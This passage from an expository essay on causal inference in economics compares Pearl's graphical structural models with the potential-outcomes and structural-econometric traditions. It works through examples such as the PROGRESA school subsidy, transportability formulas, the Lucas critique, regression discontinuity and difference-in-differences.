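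In the final model, neither inflation nor industrial production directly affects liquid deposits, contrary to the staff's starting point. Liquid deposits affect both, but monetary policy has almost none of its effect on them through liquid deposits. The researchers simulated a permanent quarter-point rise in the Federal Reserve's policy rate, then repeated the simulation with liquid deposits switched off. Switching them off changed inflation and the growth of industrial production by less than a tenth of a percentage point each.

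The p-value of 0.102 is weak support for the graph, because the researchers chose the links using the same test on the same data. The finding about monetary policy has better support, since other studies from the same period also found that M2 mattered little.

### Using errors that aren't normal

Independence tests often can't determine which way some arrows point. *Causal Inference by Independent Component Analysis* (Moneta, Entner and colleagues, 2012) introduced economists to a method that can orient all of them if the errors aren't normally distributed.

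For example, X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and Y is X plus an independent error with the same distribution. If we regress Y on X, the residual is the error, which has the same distribution whatever X is. If we regress X on Y, the slope is 0.5, and the residual is always 0 when Y is 2 or −2 but +1 or −1 when Y is 0. This residual is uncorrelated with Y but not independent of it, so the second regression must have the wrong direction. The method fails if X and the error are both normal, because the residual is then independent of the regressor in both directions.

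Moneta and colleagues assume that the variables don't affect each other in loops and that the errors, which economists call shocks, are independent. Economists can't test this independence directly because they observe only mixtures of the shocks. A financial crisis that makes every shock larger at once would violate independence even if the shocks stayed uncorrelated.

The method also requires that no more than one shock be normally distributed. Economists usually check this by testing whether the prediction errors are normal, but Junare (2026), in *Two Gaussians, Too Many*, shows that this check is inadequate because each prediction error mixes several shocks and can look non-normal even if two of them are normal. Junare proposes a test based on how the estimates vary when the economist resamples the data.

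Junare applied it to a model used to study whether uncertainty causes recessions or results from them, and found no sign that the method had failed. In this model, uncertainty in financial markets reduces economic activity after a delay and is largely unaffected by the other shocks, while uncertainty about the wider economy is mostly a response to them. An economist still has to decide what each shock represents, because the statistical results don't include labels for the shocks.

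### How reliable are the arrows?

Past values can also show the direction of an arrow. Suppose X affects Y within a month, and last month's W affects Y but not X. Y is then a collider, which shows that the arrow runs from X to Y. But if W also has a weak effect on X that the search misses, the search will find a collider that doesn't exist and may report the wrong direction.

*Graphical identification of structural vector autoregressions through lag exclusions* (Reale, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in simulations with seven variables. When no more than a third of the possible effects of one variable's past on another were present, at least 92% of the reported arrows were correct. When two thirds were present, unlimited data would have determined 148 of the 150 true arrows, but with 500 observations, equivalent to 125 years of quarterly data, only 49% of the reported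 arrows were correct. With 2,000 observations, 84% were correct.

They also analysed six US series covering 202 quarters. The search returned six arrows between series in the same quarter. Two run from consumption and investment to GDP, which includes both by definition. The other four depend on assumptions about which past effects are absent. When they resampled the data, two of these four kept their direction in 55% and 62% of the samples, and the other two reversed more often than they kept it. Reale and colleagues advise readers to treat all four as hypotheses.

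Causal discovery is no easier with company accounts. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,901 US public firms for 31 quarters, covering 71 types of corporate action and 11 items from financial statements. Annotators judged which actions directly affect which items, and the paper scored each method on how well it ranked direct effects above other pairs. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. When ranking the items for each action, the discovery methods scored between 0.53 and 0.70, while a simple correlation between the action and later values of the item scored 0.82.

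The results were poor partly because 40 of the 71 actions occurred too rarely for a simple comparison to reliably detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. The annotators may also have made mistakes, since they agreed unanimously on only 95 of the 222 pairs they classified as direct. But the researchers had used the same classifications to choose the best settings for each method, which should have raised the scores.

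### Weak theory and convenient theory

If search algorithms can't supply a reliable graph, the analyst has to rely on prior knowledge. Hoover and colleagues think economic theory is too weak to give more than broad guidance on many important problems. On that view, an economist who draws a graph of the whole economy is guessing about most of the missing arrows, and these guesses are strong because each missing arrow means a direct effect is exactly zero. In 1980, Christopher Sims similarly called the restrictions in large macroeconomic models "incredible".

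Pearl answers that the analyst doesn't have to start with a known graph, but can allow every arrow and then ask which ones must be absent to answer a particular question. If the answer depends on a missing arrow, Pearl argues, other approaches need an equally strong assumption, although their users may hide it behind a phrase like "as if randomized". This is a good reply to people who think they can avoid such assumptions by avoiding graphs. It doesn't help much with a national economy, where so many arrows are plausible that economists may be able to answer few questions with a graph that includes them all.

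Economists can sometimes make up for a missing restriction on the arrows by restricting the form of the equations. Pearl's complaint that they often do so out of habit is most convincing where economic theory has no bearing on the choice. For example, the idea that people choose the best option they can afford gives no reason to think their tastes are normally distributed, but assuming a normal distribution makes many models much easier to solve.

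The complaint is weaker against the theory of choice itself, because data can refute some of its consequences. Under the theory, households buy the same things when their incomes and all prices double, whatever the shape of their preferences. If their purchases change, the theory or the economist's account of their circumstances is wrong. An economist can also check a convenient assumption against bounds that don't require it. The bounds for the first city's lottery, for example, ruled out the straight line.

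## How does each tradition predict the effect of a policy in a new place, or of one never tried?

A government that is choosing a policy usually needs a forecast, and its data come from another time, another population or a different policy. Heckman and Pinto sort policy questions into four classes. PROGRESA, the Mexican programme that pays families to keep children in school, gives an example of each:

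| Class of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Evaluate a past programme | Did the payments raise attendance in the villages that received them? |
| Explain its mechanism | Did they work by making up for the wages that children give up? |
| Forecast its effect elsewhere | Would the same payments raise attendance in cities? |
| Forecast a policy never tried | What if the government paid only for finishing ninth grade? |

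In 2008 Heckman listed three classes of policy question, without a separate one for mechanisms. He complained that studies of past programmes often treat the programme as a black box, so results from different programmes don't build general knowledge. Computer scientists have concentrated on forecasting the effects of a known programme in a new place. Heckman and Pinto write that economists created causal models to forecast the effects of new policies.

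### Marschak's monopolist

In 1953 Marschak asked how much a forecaster needs to know, using the example of a monopolist whose product the government taxes. Here is a version with invented numbers. The monopolist can sell q units at a price of 100 − q, each unit costs 20 to make, and the tax is τ per unit. Profit is (80 − τ − q) × q, which is largest when

```
q = 40 − τ/2
```

Suppose output was 38, 36 and 34 in years when the tax was 4, 8 and 12. A line through these points predicts an output of 35 for a tax of 10. The government can make this forecast without knowing anything about demand or costs.

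If the tax has always been 4, there is no data on how output responds to a change. The government must then infer the response from demand, costs and the assumption that the firm maximizes profit. The firm needs less information. If it has tried different output levels under the old tax, it knows the profit at each and can subtract 6 per unit to find the profit under a tax of 10. Profit at 38 units falls from 1,444 to 1,216, while profit at 35 units would be 1,225, so the firm should produce less.

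The lesson, which Heckman calls Marschak's maxim, is to estimate only what the question requires. Suppose the city's existing college grants have moved enrolment between 20% and 60%, and a new grant would raise it from 40% to 50%. The city needs only the average effect of college on the people whose reluctance ranks between 0.40 and 0.50, not the effect on people who would refuse any grant. If the marginal treatment effect follows the falling curve 0.45 − 0.5r, that average is 0.225, and the share of people with well-paid jobs would rise by about 2.3 percentage points.

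### Carrying a result to another population

Suppose an experiment finds that a training programme raises test scores by 10 points for young people and 2 points for old people. If half the population is young, the average effect is 6 points. In a population where only a fifth is young, it is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 points. This reweighting is correct if the two populations don't differ in anything else that changes the effect. Economists call the general problem of applying results from one population to another external validity, and computer scientists call it transportability.

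Hünermund and Bareinboim explain a graphical method that Pearl and Bareinboim developed. The analyst draws one causal graph for both populations and adds selection nodes, labelled S. An arrow from S into a variable means that the variable's equation, or the distribution of its background factors, may differ between the two populations. An analyst who leaves out the arrow assumes that neither differs.

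```
  S → Age → Test score ← Programme
```

Let Z be a set of variables that the analyst has measured and the treatment doesn't affect. If Z d-separates S from the outcome once we hold the treatment constant and delete the arrows into it, then

```
P*(y | do(t)) = Σ_z P(y | do(t), z) P*(z)
```

The star marks the new population. The first factor comes from the experiment, and the second can come from a census of the new population. If S points only into the treatment, the two populations differ only in how people normally come to be treated, and the experimental result applies to the new population without reweighting.

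Hünermund and Bareinboim's example is an experiment in two Indian cities, Vadodara and Mumbai, that gave schools an extra teacher for third and fourth graders who had fallen behind. Maths gains were similar in both cities, but language gains were smaller in Mumbai, where children already read better. Hünermund and Bareinboim suppose that the cities differ only in family income. An analyst could then predict the effect in Mumbai, without running an experiment there, by reweighting the effects at each income level in Vadodara to match Mumbai's incomes. But the original researchers also mentioned that Mumbai's schools were better equipped. If equipment affects learning directly, the diagram needs another arrow from S, and reweighting by income isn't enough.

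One unmeasured variable can also make the method fail. Suppose parents' education affects both income and reading:

```
  S  →  Income  ←  Parents' education
             ↘        ↙
              Reading  ←  Extra teacher
```

Income is now a collider, so holding it constant makes S and parents' education dependent. A poor family in the richer city probably has less educated parents than an equally poor family in the other city. So children at the same income level are not comparable across the cities, and no other formula works for this graph either.

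Populations can also differ in what happens after treatment begins, such as how carefully staff carry out a programme, since pilot projects often have unusually well-qualified staff. If nothing confounds the relation between the programme and the quality of its delivery, the analyst can replace P*(z) in the formula with P*(z | t), the distribution of delivery quality in the new population's own programme. This requires some people there to be in the programme already, so it doesn't help a city that hasn't started one.

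In 2012 Bareinboim and Pearl proved that the do-calculus can derive a transport formula whenever one exists, and a year later they published an algorithm that finds it. Like the earlier completeness theorem, this result assumes the graph is given. If an analyst isn't willing to assume that any mechanism is the same in both populations, they have to draw an arrow from S into every variable, and then no findings from one population can be transported to the other.

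Transportability is part of a larger project called data fusion, which combines experiments, surveys and biased samples to answer one question. Wage data, for example, are a biased sample because they normally cover only people who have jobs. If the wage people are offered affects whether they work, the analyst cannot recover the effect of schooling on wages without assumptions about the form of the equations. Heckman's 1979 correction makes such an assumption. If employment depends only on measured variables such as age and number of children, and these also account for the confounding, the analyst can estimate effects among workers and weight them by census figures for the whole population.

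Heckman and Pinto also accuse this work of reinvention, calling it econometric forecasting "without any fresh insights". That is fair for the reweighting formula, which Hünermund and Bareinboim themselves describe as well known in econometrics, but not for the test of when the formula applies. Economists usually state the necessary assumption directly, for instance that the city makes no difference among families with the same income. The example of parents' education shows how easily that assumption can be false, and how hard it would be to notice the error without a graph. Econometricians also had no general procedure for finding a different formula when simple reweighting fails.

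### Policies nobody has tried

A transport formula starts from a population in which someone has received the treatment, and for a new policy there may be no such population. An arrow from a school subsidy to attendance means that the subsidy may affect attendance, but we can't use it to predict the effect of 100 pesos if no family in the data received a subsidy. The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that we need forecasts because the future differs from the past, but can make them only because it is also similar.

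Economists therefore look for something that has varied in the past and that, in theory, affects people in the same way as the new policy. The tax and the production cost affect the monopolist's profit only through their sum. If output fell from 38 to 35 when the cost rose from 20 to 26 with the tax at 4, then raising the tax from 4 to 10 with the cost at 20 would have the same effect.

Todd and Wolpin (2023), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, apply this reasoning to a proposed welfare benefit for unmarried mothers who don't work outside the home. With invented weekly amounts, consider a woman who would be offered the benefit and another who lives without it:

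| | Total income if she works | Total income if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Wage $400, other income $100, benefit $150 | $500 | $250 |
| Wage $250, other income $250, no benefit | $500 | $250 |

Both women face the same choice, so the share of women like the second who work now predicts the share of women like the first who would work under the programme. By repeating this comparison for everyone in a survey, the analyst can forecast how the programme would affect employment before it starts, without assuming a particular form for women's preferences.

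The method assumes that preferences are unrelated to wages and other income. It also assumes that nobody minds being on welfare, and data from before the programme can't show whether that is true. Surveys record wages only for women who work, so the analyst also has to assume a distribution for the wages that other women could earn.

An SCM can represent this argument if the analyst adds the two possible incomes as variables and draws no direct arrow from the benefit to the decision to work. But the forecast also requires the equation that turns a benefit into those incomes, because the arrows don't show the arithmetic.

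Daniel McFadden faced the same problem in the 1970s, when he forecast how many commuters would use BART, the new rail system in the San Francisco Bay area. He treated each way of travelling as a bundle of features, such as time and cost, and estimated from commuters' existing choices how much each feature mattered to them. A train was then a new bundle of familiar features. In the simplest version of his model, each way of travelling j has a value Vⱼ, and the share of people who choose it is

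```
P(j) = exp(Vⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Vₖ)
```

Suppose V falls by 0.05 for each minute and 0.5 for each dollar. A 30-minute drive that costs $3 has a value of −3, and a 60-minute bus ride that costs $2 has a value of −4, so 73% of commuters drive and 27% take the bus. A 50-minute train ride that costs $3 also has a value of −4. If the train opens, the model predicts that 21% will take it, 58% will drive and 21% will take the bus. In this prediction, the train attracts the same proportion of drivers as of bus passengers, which may be wrong if bus passengers find the train a closer substitute than drivers do.

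McFadden reported in his Nobel lecture that he and his colleagues had predicted that 6.3% of commuters would use BART, and 6.2% did. The official forecast had been 15%.

### A school subsidy in Mexico

Randomized experiments allow a stricter test. An economist can fit a model to people who didn't receive a programme, forecast its effect and compare the forecast with the experimental result. David Wise tried this in 1985 with a housing subsidy, but other researchers were slow to follow. The best-known example is *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (Todd and Wolpin, 2003), a study of PROGRESA. The journal version is *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Wolpin and Todd, 2006).

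The Mexican government randomly assigned 320 of 506 poor rural villages to the programme and used the other 186 as controls. Families in the programme received an average of $55 a month, about a quarter of their income, and most of this depended on their children attending at least 85% of school days. Todd and Wolpin used data from families who had not received a subsidy, both in the control villages and in the other villages before payments began.

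The direct cost of schooling didn't vary either, so the data didn't show how families respond to changes in that cost. But children who attend school give up wages, and those wages varied with age, sex and distance from a city. As with the welfare benefit, paying a family 100 pesos for attendance gives it the same options as adding 100 pesos to its income and taking 100 pesos off the wage its child could earn.

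In the model, a couple decides each year whether to have another child and whether each of their children goes to school, works for pay or stays at home. They care about consumption, the number of children, their children's schooling and their children's time at home, and they consider how each choice affects later years. Todd and Wolpin calculated the couple's best choices by working backwards from the year the wife turns 59. They allowed for three unobserved types of family, which differ in traits such as how much they value schooling. After estimating the model, they added the subsidy to the family budget and recalculated the choices.

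For children aged 12 to 15 in the subsidized villages, the forecast was close:

| Attendance with the subsidy | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Girls | 74.9% | 74.4% |
| Boys | 77.1% | 76.3% |

Predicting the size of the subsidy's effect is a harder test of the model, because most of these children would have gone to school anyway. In the experiment, the subsidy raised girls' attendance by 7.9 to 10.3 percentage points, depending on the comparison. The model predicted a rise of 10.1 points when Todd and Wolpin started from the treated villages' data for 1997, and slightly less than that range when they started from the control villages.

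The model did worse for boys, predicting about the same effect as for girls, while the experiment found smaller effects that were mostly indistinguishable from zero. It also overestimated attendance among children who had finished sixth grade but were behind for their age, by 7.2 percentage points for girls and 8.4 for boys. These errors matter because the payments were largest for secondary school, although the experimental estimates for this group were imprecise. The model overestimated the average wages of working girls by 28% too, and the whole forecast depends on how families respond to wages.

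Todd and Wolpin went on to simulate policies that the experiment hadn't included. Without a subsidy, the model predicts that girls complete 6.29 years of school by the age of 16. The table shows how much each policy would add if it were in place throughout the parents' marriage:

| Policy | Extra years of school for girls | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The actual subsidy | 0.54 | About 26,000 pesos per family |
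| Twice the subsidy | 1.01 | More than twice as much |
| Larger payments, but only from sixth grade | 0.68 | The same |
| 5,000 pesos a year with no conditions | About 0.1 | Roughly ten times as much |
| Perfectly enforced attendance from 6 to 15 | 2.00 | Not estimated |

A simulated bonus of 30,000 pesos for each child who finished ninth grade raised the share who did so by about ten percentage points. But fewer children finished sixth grade than with no programme, apparently because families concentrated on the children most likely to earn the bonus.

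The experiment supports some of these forecasts more than others. The forecast for doubling the subsidy has more support because it changes the amount of a payment whose effect the researchers had checked. The forecast for the bonus depends on families planning years ahead, which a one-year comparison of attendance barely tests.

The study also assumes that families treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of their children's wages. Orazio Attanasio, Costas Meghir and Ana Santiago modelled the same programme but allowed the two to have different effects. To estimate the difference, they had to use data from families who had received the subsidy, so they could no longer use those families' choices as an independent test of the model.

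### How reliable are such forecasts?

The results of other tests are mixed. Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and Wise studied a firm that offered older workers a bonus to retire in 1982. They fitted several models to earlier data. A structural model that allowed for workers' planning predicted departures better than a standard statistical model. In a 1997 paper, Michael Keane and Wolpin forecast the careers of young American men. Their structural model did better than a simpler alternative for white-collar jobs and worse for blue-collar jobs.

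Economists had less success predicting the effects of the negative income tax, a guaranteed income that shrinks as people earn more. American experiments in the 1970s measured how much less people worked under it. A 1987 review by Gary Burtless found that estimates from non-experimental data generally implied a somewhat larger reduction in work than the experiments did. Todd and Wolpin point out that the experiments also had design problems, so economists couldn't assume that errors in the models caused the difference.

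In a well-run experiment the treated and control groups differ only by chance, so if a model's forecast misses the result by more than chance can explain, something is wrong with the model. An accurate forecast is weaker evidence that the model is right, because two mistakes can cancel out. Researchers also tend to revise a model until it fits, and a test protects against this only if they don't see the result in advance. Todd had co-written evaluations of PROGRESA before she and Wolpin published their forecast, so theirs wasn't a blind test. Published tests probably make structural models look better than they are, because a researcher whose forecast fails can change the model and try again.

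### When people react to the policy

The large macroeconomic models of the 1960s and 1970s produced some of the best-known failures. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that their equations were unreliable when policy changed, because people adjust their behaviour to the policy they expect. This became known as the Lucas critique. Heckman and Pinto see it as Marschak's argument, updated for a world in which people face uncertainty.

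Suppose, for example, that households spend 90% of a rise in income that they expect to last and 30% of one they expect to be temporary. In the past, half of all income changes were of each kind, so spending rose by an average of 60 cents for every extra dollar. An economist who relies on this figure will predict that a $100 tax cut raises spending by $60. But spending rises by $90 if the government announces a permanent cut, and by $30 if it announces a one-off rebate. The 60-cent figure described the past data correctly, but it wasn't autonomous, because it depended on the mix of lasting and temporary changes in those data.

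Pearl answers that the critics are posing the wrong query. If a policy I is meant to change income but also changes expectations, the analyst should calculate P(y | do(I)) instead of P(y | do(x)), where x is income alone. Pearl calls leaving the side effects out of the query a "query misspecification" and considers it as serious as a mistake in the model. He adds that the person asking is responsible for getting the query right.

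Pearl's distinction is useful because "raise income by $100" describes two policies with very different effects. But specifying the query is not enough if the model contains only income and spending. The model also needs a variable for expectations and an equation for how policy changes them, both of which the analyst must supply. Pearl accepts that Lucas was asking for a correctly specified model as well as the right question. Economists after Lucas tried to build such a model by representing preferences and expectations separately, on the theory that a change of policy alters people's expectations but not their preferences.

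Todd and Wolpin also had to consider expectations. Families in the control villages might have guessed that they would soon receive the subsidy and kept their children in school to qualify. If so, the model would have fitted the data from before the programme better than the data from 1998, after the programme had begun elsewhere. The model fitted both years about equally well, so they found no strong sign of this problem.

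They couldn't check for side effects on wages in the same way. If a national programme takes many children out of work, employers may have to pay the children still working more, which would tempt some families to take their children out of school again. The model holds wages constant, so its long-run forecasts may be too optimistic.

Jeremy Lise, Shannon Seitz and Jeffrey Smith included such effects in a study of a Canadian experiment that paid people to leave welfare for full-time work. They fitted their model to the control group, and the model matched how quickly the treated group moved into jobs. They then simulated making the same offer to everyone eligible. In the simulation, some people stayed on welfare longer to qualify, and those who took jobs made it harder for others to find work. These effects substantially changed the cost-benefit comparison suggested by the experiment.

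## Why do most applied economists use neither graphs nor full structural models?

To forecast how new school subsidies would work in Mexico, Todd and Wolpin had to model a couple's choices until the wife turned 59. An economist who only wants to know whether the existing subsidy raised attendance doesn't need such a model. The government randomly chose which villages received the subsidy, so the difference in attendance between villages with and without it estimates the effect.

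Much of applied economics now follows this simpler plan, known as the design-based approach. Researchers look for an experiment, or a natural experiment in which a rule or an accident determines who gets the treatment. They use potential outcomes to state the assumption that makes the comparison fair, and then estimate one effect.

Joshua Angrist's classic 1990 study used the Vietnam draft lottery to estimate the effect of military service on later earnings. A man's lottery number can serve as an instrument for service if it affects his earnings only through service. A causal graph represents this assumption for everyone with one missing arrow, but Imbens finds it helpful to consider always-takers and never-takers separately. An unlucky number probably made little difference to an always-taker, who would have volunteered anyway, but it may have led a never-taker to stay in college to avoid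 the draft, which could have raised his pay.

Imbens traces the approach partly to a 1983 article by the economist Edward Leamer, "Let's Take the Con Out of Econometrics". In Leamer's fable, two farmers have the same data showing that crops grow better under trees where birds roost, but one credits the droppings and the other the shade. Economists who shared his distrust of elaborate models turned to natural experiments with few variables, a change that Angrist and Pischke later named the credibility revolution. The same distrust applies to large structural models and large graphs, since both require the researcher to defend many assumptions at once.

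### Translating between the languages

An SCM generates potential outcomes, and Wang and colleagues explain how to translate in the other direction. Suppose someone would earn $10 an hour without a degree and $14 with one. We set that person's background variable to the pair (10, 14) and write an equation in which pay equals the first number if T = 0 and the second if T = 1. We can turn any set of potential outcomes into a structural equation this way, even if nobody knows why a degree raises pay. The translation requires a well-defined treatment, no effect of one person's treatment on another person's outcome, and an equation that stays the same however people come to be treated.

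SCMs usually come with stronger assumptions than potential outcomes do. Wang and colleagues consider a characteristic, a treatment and an outcome, each with two values. A person has one value of the characteristic, two potential treatments and four potential outcomes. These seven yes-or-no values have 128 possible combinations, so describing a population takes 127 free numbers. Assuming that treatment is unrelated to each potential outcome among people with the same value of the characteristic leaves 123 free numbers, while assuming an SCM with independent errors leaves only 19. The weaker assumption is enough to identify the average treatment effect, as long as some people with each value of the characteristic get the treatment and some don't.

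### Assumptions about shape

Imbens gives five features of potential outcomes that may explain their popularity in economics. Pearl (2020) answers each in *On Imbens’s Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics*. He argues generally that the SCM framework already contains potential outcomes and adds graphs to them, so there is no separate "DAG approach", and economists who avoid the framework only deprive themselves of tools.

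The first feature Imbens lists is that potential outcomes easily express restrictions on shape, such as monotonicity. Pearl answers that he writes monotonicity with the same inequality. This defends the SCM framework well, but the inequality isn't in the graph, and two of the most popular research designs in economics depend on assumptions of this kind.

Regression discontinuity is one of them. Suppose a university gives a scholarship to every applicant who scores at least 60 on an entrance exam. W is the score, T is the scholarship and Y is later hourly pay:

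```
      W
    ↙   ↘
  T  →  Y
```

By the back-door criterion, we should control for the score. But applicants with the same score all get the scholarship or all miss it, so we can't compare recipients with non-recipients who have the same score. Instead, we compare applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it. If average pay approaches $20.00 as scores rise towards 60, and $21.50 as they fall towards 60, the estimated effect for applicants at the cut-off is $1.50.

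This works if average pay with the scholarship and average pay without it would both change smoothly around a score of 60. The graph has the same three arrows whether or not that is true. The graph would help with a different problem, such as a mentoring scheme that also starts at 60, because the mentoring would add a second path from the score to pay. Researchers also worry that examiners who know the rule will raise a 58 to a 60, so they check for a jump in the number of applicants at the cut-off. Imbens thinks plotting pay and the number of applicants against the score explains the design better than any causal graph does.

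Difference-in-differences is the other design. Suppose a state introduces college grants and enrolment rises from 40% to 50%, while in a neighbouring state without grants it rises from 30% to 36%. The estimate is (50 − 40) − (36 − 30) = 4 percentage points. It relies on parallel trends, which means that without the grants enrolment would have changed by the same amount in both states:

```
E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | grant state] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | neighbour]
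```

The subscripts stand for the years before and after the change. But enrolment in the neighbouring state grew by a fifth. If enrolment in the first state would also have grown by a fifth without the grants, it would have reached 48%, and the grants added only 2 points. We can't use a nonparametric graph to choose between 4 and 2, because its arrows are the same whether the influences of state and year add or multiply. Heckman and Pinto note that methods using repeated observations commonly assume separability, which here would mean that the two influences add.

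Studies of twins have the same feature. Economists compare the difference in twins' pay with the difference in their schooling, assuming that their shared background affects both twins' pay equally. Imbens finds that assumption hard to capture in a graph. An SCM can include it as a restriction on the equations, so Pearl is right that his framework can express all three designs. But in each design, the researcher has to defend an assumption that the graph leaves out.

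### Economic models and causes nobody can change

The second feature Imbens lists is that potential outcomes fit the way economists think about markets. In 1930 Tinbergen wrote n(π) for total demand and a(π) for total supply at "any imaginable price" π, and defined the actual price as the one that makes them equal. Pearl replies that early economists thought in terms of functions, and that the phrase "potential outcome" came into use late. Both descriptions fit Tinbergen's notation, because n(π) is a function that gives the amount people would buy at each price, including prices that may never occur.

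Imbens and Pearl disagree more seriously about what can count as a cause. Imbens wants a cause to be something a person could change, at least in principle. Losing weight through exercise, diet or surgery may affect the risk of death differently, so he doesn't know what "the effect of obesity" means until someone specifies how the weight is lost. Pearl defines that effect by an imagined intervention that changes obesity and nothing else. Imbens recalls a course he taught with Rubin in 1995, in which they judged the "causal effect of child poverty" too vague to study. The discussion led to a study of lottery winners.

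In response, Pearl says that the founders of econometrics would have written damage as a function of an earthquake's intensity without hesitation, while users of potential outcomes would spend weeks debating whether an earthquake is a treatment. His example is good because an engineer writing a building code needs that function, even though nobody can set the intensity. Heckman and Pinto also reject the idea that only experimental manipulation can define a cause. Imbens's rule is useful for the narrower purpose of stopping researchers from giving policy advice about changes that no policy could make.

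### Small models and the choice of controls

Imbens's third feature is that popular designs involve few variables, and economists have already worked out when those designs identify an effect. He quotes the economist Jason Abaluck, who called it "insane" to base conclusions on a graph with 100 variables because nobody could follow the analysis. Abaluck would rather find a design that reduces the problem to a familiar one. Imbens adds two arrows to Pearl's graph of eelworms and oats to show how easy it is to leave out an arrow that belongs there. The birds that eat the worms may also eat the crop, and fumigation may affect the birds. He thinks finding a believable graph is much harder than working out what follows from it.

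Pearl answers that most instruments in economics are valid only if the researcher also controls for certain variables, and that nobody can choose those variables "once and for all". Users of potential outcomes usually advise controlling for every relevant variable that precedes the treatment. This can create bias if one of those variables is a collider, as in the debating club example.

Pearl and Imbens disagree about an example from *The Book of Why* on smoking and lung cancer. Attitudes to social norms affect both smoking and seat belt use, and attitudes to health affect both seat belt use and cancer. If these attitudes have no other effects, controlling for seat belt use creates bias. Imbens objects that attitudes to health surely affect smoking too. If they do, the estimate is biased whether or not we control for seat belt use, and we have to guess which bias is smaller. He cites work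 by Peng Ding and Luke Miratrix that suggests controlling may often be better.

Gorbach and colleagues report that simulations usually find this kind of bias to be small, though they construct an extreme case with coin tosses in which an effect of 16 percentage points shrinks to 6. They also show that researchers can introduce the bias through their choice of sample, without adding a control variable. One study of premature birth and childhood diabetes included only mothers without diabetes. A mother's social position may affect both her own diabetes and premature birth, while her genes may affect both her own diabetes and her child's. Excluding mothers with diabetes therefore has the same effect as controlling for a collider.

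Pearl has the better argument here, because economists have to choose controls and samples, and even a small graph can reveal a mistake in that choice. His suspicion that economists stick to small models partly to hide missed opportunities is harder to support, because small models are also easier to defend.

A graph can occasionally reveal a new way to identify an effect. In one puzzle from *The Book of Why*, C affects G, G affects the treatment T, and T affects the outcome Y. C also shares one unobserved cause with T and another with Y:

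```
  C → G → T → Y        C ↔ T        C ↔ Y
```

If we control for neither C nor G, the path T ← G ← C ↔ Y stays open. If we control for either of them, we open T ↔ C ↔ Y, because C is a collider on that path and G is its descendant. But if somebody set G to a fixed value g, C would no longer affect T through G, and nothing would confound T and Y. Therefore

```
                  P(t, y | do(g))     Σ_c P(y | c, g, t) P(t | c, g) P(c)
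P(y | do(t))  =  ─────────────────  =  ────────────────────────────────────
                    P(t | do(g))            Σ_c P(t | c, g) P(c)
```

Imbens complained that the book offers no real situation that this graph describes. Gorbach and colleagues point to a 2021 paper by Helske, Tikka and Karvanen, who used a graph of this kind to study how education affects income in Finland, with primary school grades as G. The formula would be hard to guess without the graph. But one application is not enough to make the method standard, and readers have to accept the assumption behind every missing arrow.

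### Effects that differ between people

The fourth feature is that potential outcomes make it natural to let effects vary. Pearl replies that nonparametric structural equations have allowed this since 1995 and also handle mediation and the transfer of results to new populations.

Imbens's best evidence is another example in *The Book of Why*. Alice left education after high school, has six years of experience and earns $81,000. To predict what she would earn with a college degree, the book assumes linear equations, calculates how far her pay differs from the prediction for someone with her education and experience, and adds the same difference to the prediction for a graduate. Imbens objects that someone who earns more than most high-school leavers needn't earn more than most graduates if she had a degree. An excellent mechanic might be a mediocre accountant, and Roy built his model of occupational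 choice on such differences.

Pearl's framework doesn't require the assumption, since Alice's background variables could include separate talents for each job. But then the data wouldn't determine her salary as a graduate. Both frameworks can represent people who differ in this way, but writing Y(0) and Y(1) separately makes it harder to assume by accident that someone's advantage in one carries over to the other.

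### Estimates from real samples

Imbens's fifth feature is the close connection between potential outcomes and statistical practice. His leading example is the propensity score, a person's probability of getting the treatment given their measured characteristics. Paul Rosenbaum and Rubin proved in 1983 that if controlling for all the characteristics removes confounding, controlling for this one number does too. So if some 50-year-olds with little schooling and some 25-year-olds with a lot of it all have a 30% chance of joining a training programme, a researcher can group them together. According to Cinelli and colleagues, Rosenbaum and Rubin's article had almost 40,000 citations by 2025 and was gaining 3,000 a year.

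Pearl objects that researchers have mistaken the score for a way to reduce confounding. He is right that it can't repair a bad choice of variables. In the debating-club example, a score based on club membership would reproduce the 75-cent bias exactly. But this doesn't answer Imbens, who is talking about what researchers do after choosing the variables. They may find hardly any untreated people who resemble the treated ones, or an instrument that barely changes the treatment. Pearl's theory doesn't address these problems because it assumes unlimited data.

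Imbens also argues that economists adopt new methods when they see them work on questions they care about. Psychologists published the regression discontinuity design in 1960, but economists ignored it until several striking applications appeared around 2000. Writers on graphs had mostly offered "toy" models, which sometimes looked to Imbens like solutions without a real problem.

Pearl concedes that there is "much truth" in this, but blames economists for rejecting graphs before trying them. He claims that no econometrics paper had acknowledged the SCM as an alternative or complement to potential outcomes. This is an exaggeration, since Heckman and Pinto had compared their approach with the do-calculus in an econometrics journal, which also published Pearl's essay on Haavelmo.

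Pearl makes a stronger point about epidemiology, where graphs came into common use after an influential 1999 article he wrote with Sander Greenland and Robins. He had earlier called the problems in the two fields "strikingly similar". If so, economists could have used graphs too. This is probably partly because epidemiologists more often rely on controlling for measured variables, where graphs help most, while economists look for an accident or a rule that spares them from choosing which variables to control for.

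### Are local effects useful?

Structural economists have a different complaint about design-based work. Heckman and Pinto stress that the local effect on compliers depends on which instrument the researcher has. Angus Deaton argued in 2010 that researchers were letting the available instrument determine which question they answered.

In the same year, Heckman and Sergio Urzúa examined choices with more than two options. Suppose a new four-year college opens in a town. Of the students it attracts, 60% would otherwise have gone to a two-year college and gain $2 an hour, while 40% would have stopped studying and gain $6. An instrumental-variable estimate averages the two gains, giving 0.6 × $2 + 0.4 × $6 = $3.60 an hour. A government deciding whether to expand two-year colleges needs the separate figures, and a structural model of the choice may be able to provide them.

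Imbens replied in "Better LATE Than Nothing", where LATE stands for local average treatment effect. He accepted that compliers are seldom the group a researcher would have picked, but argued that a credible answer about them is still worth having when the data can't support one about everybody.

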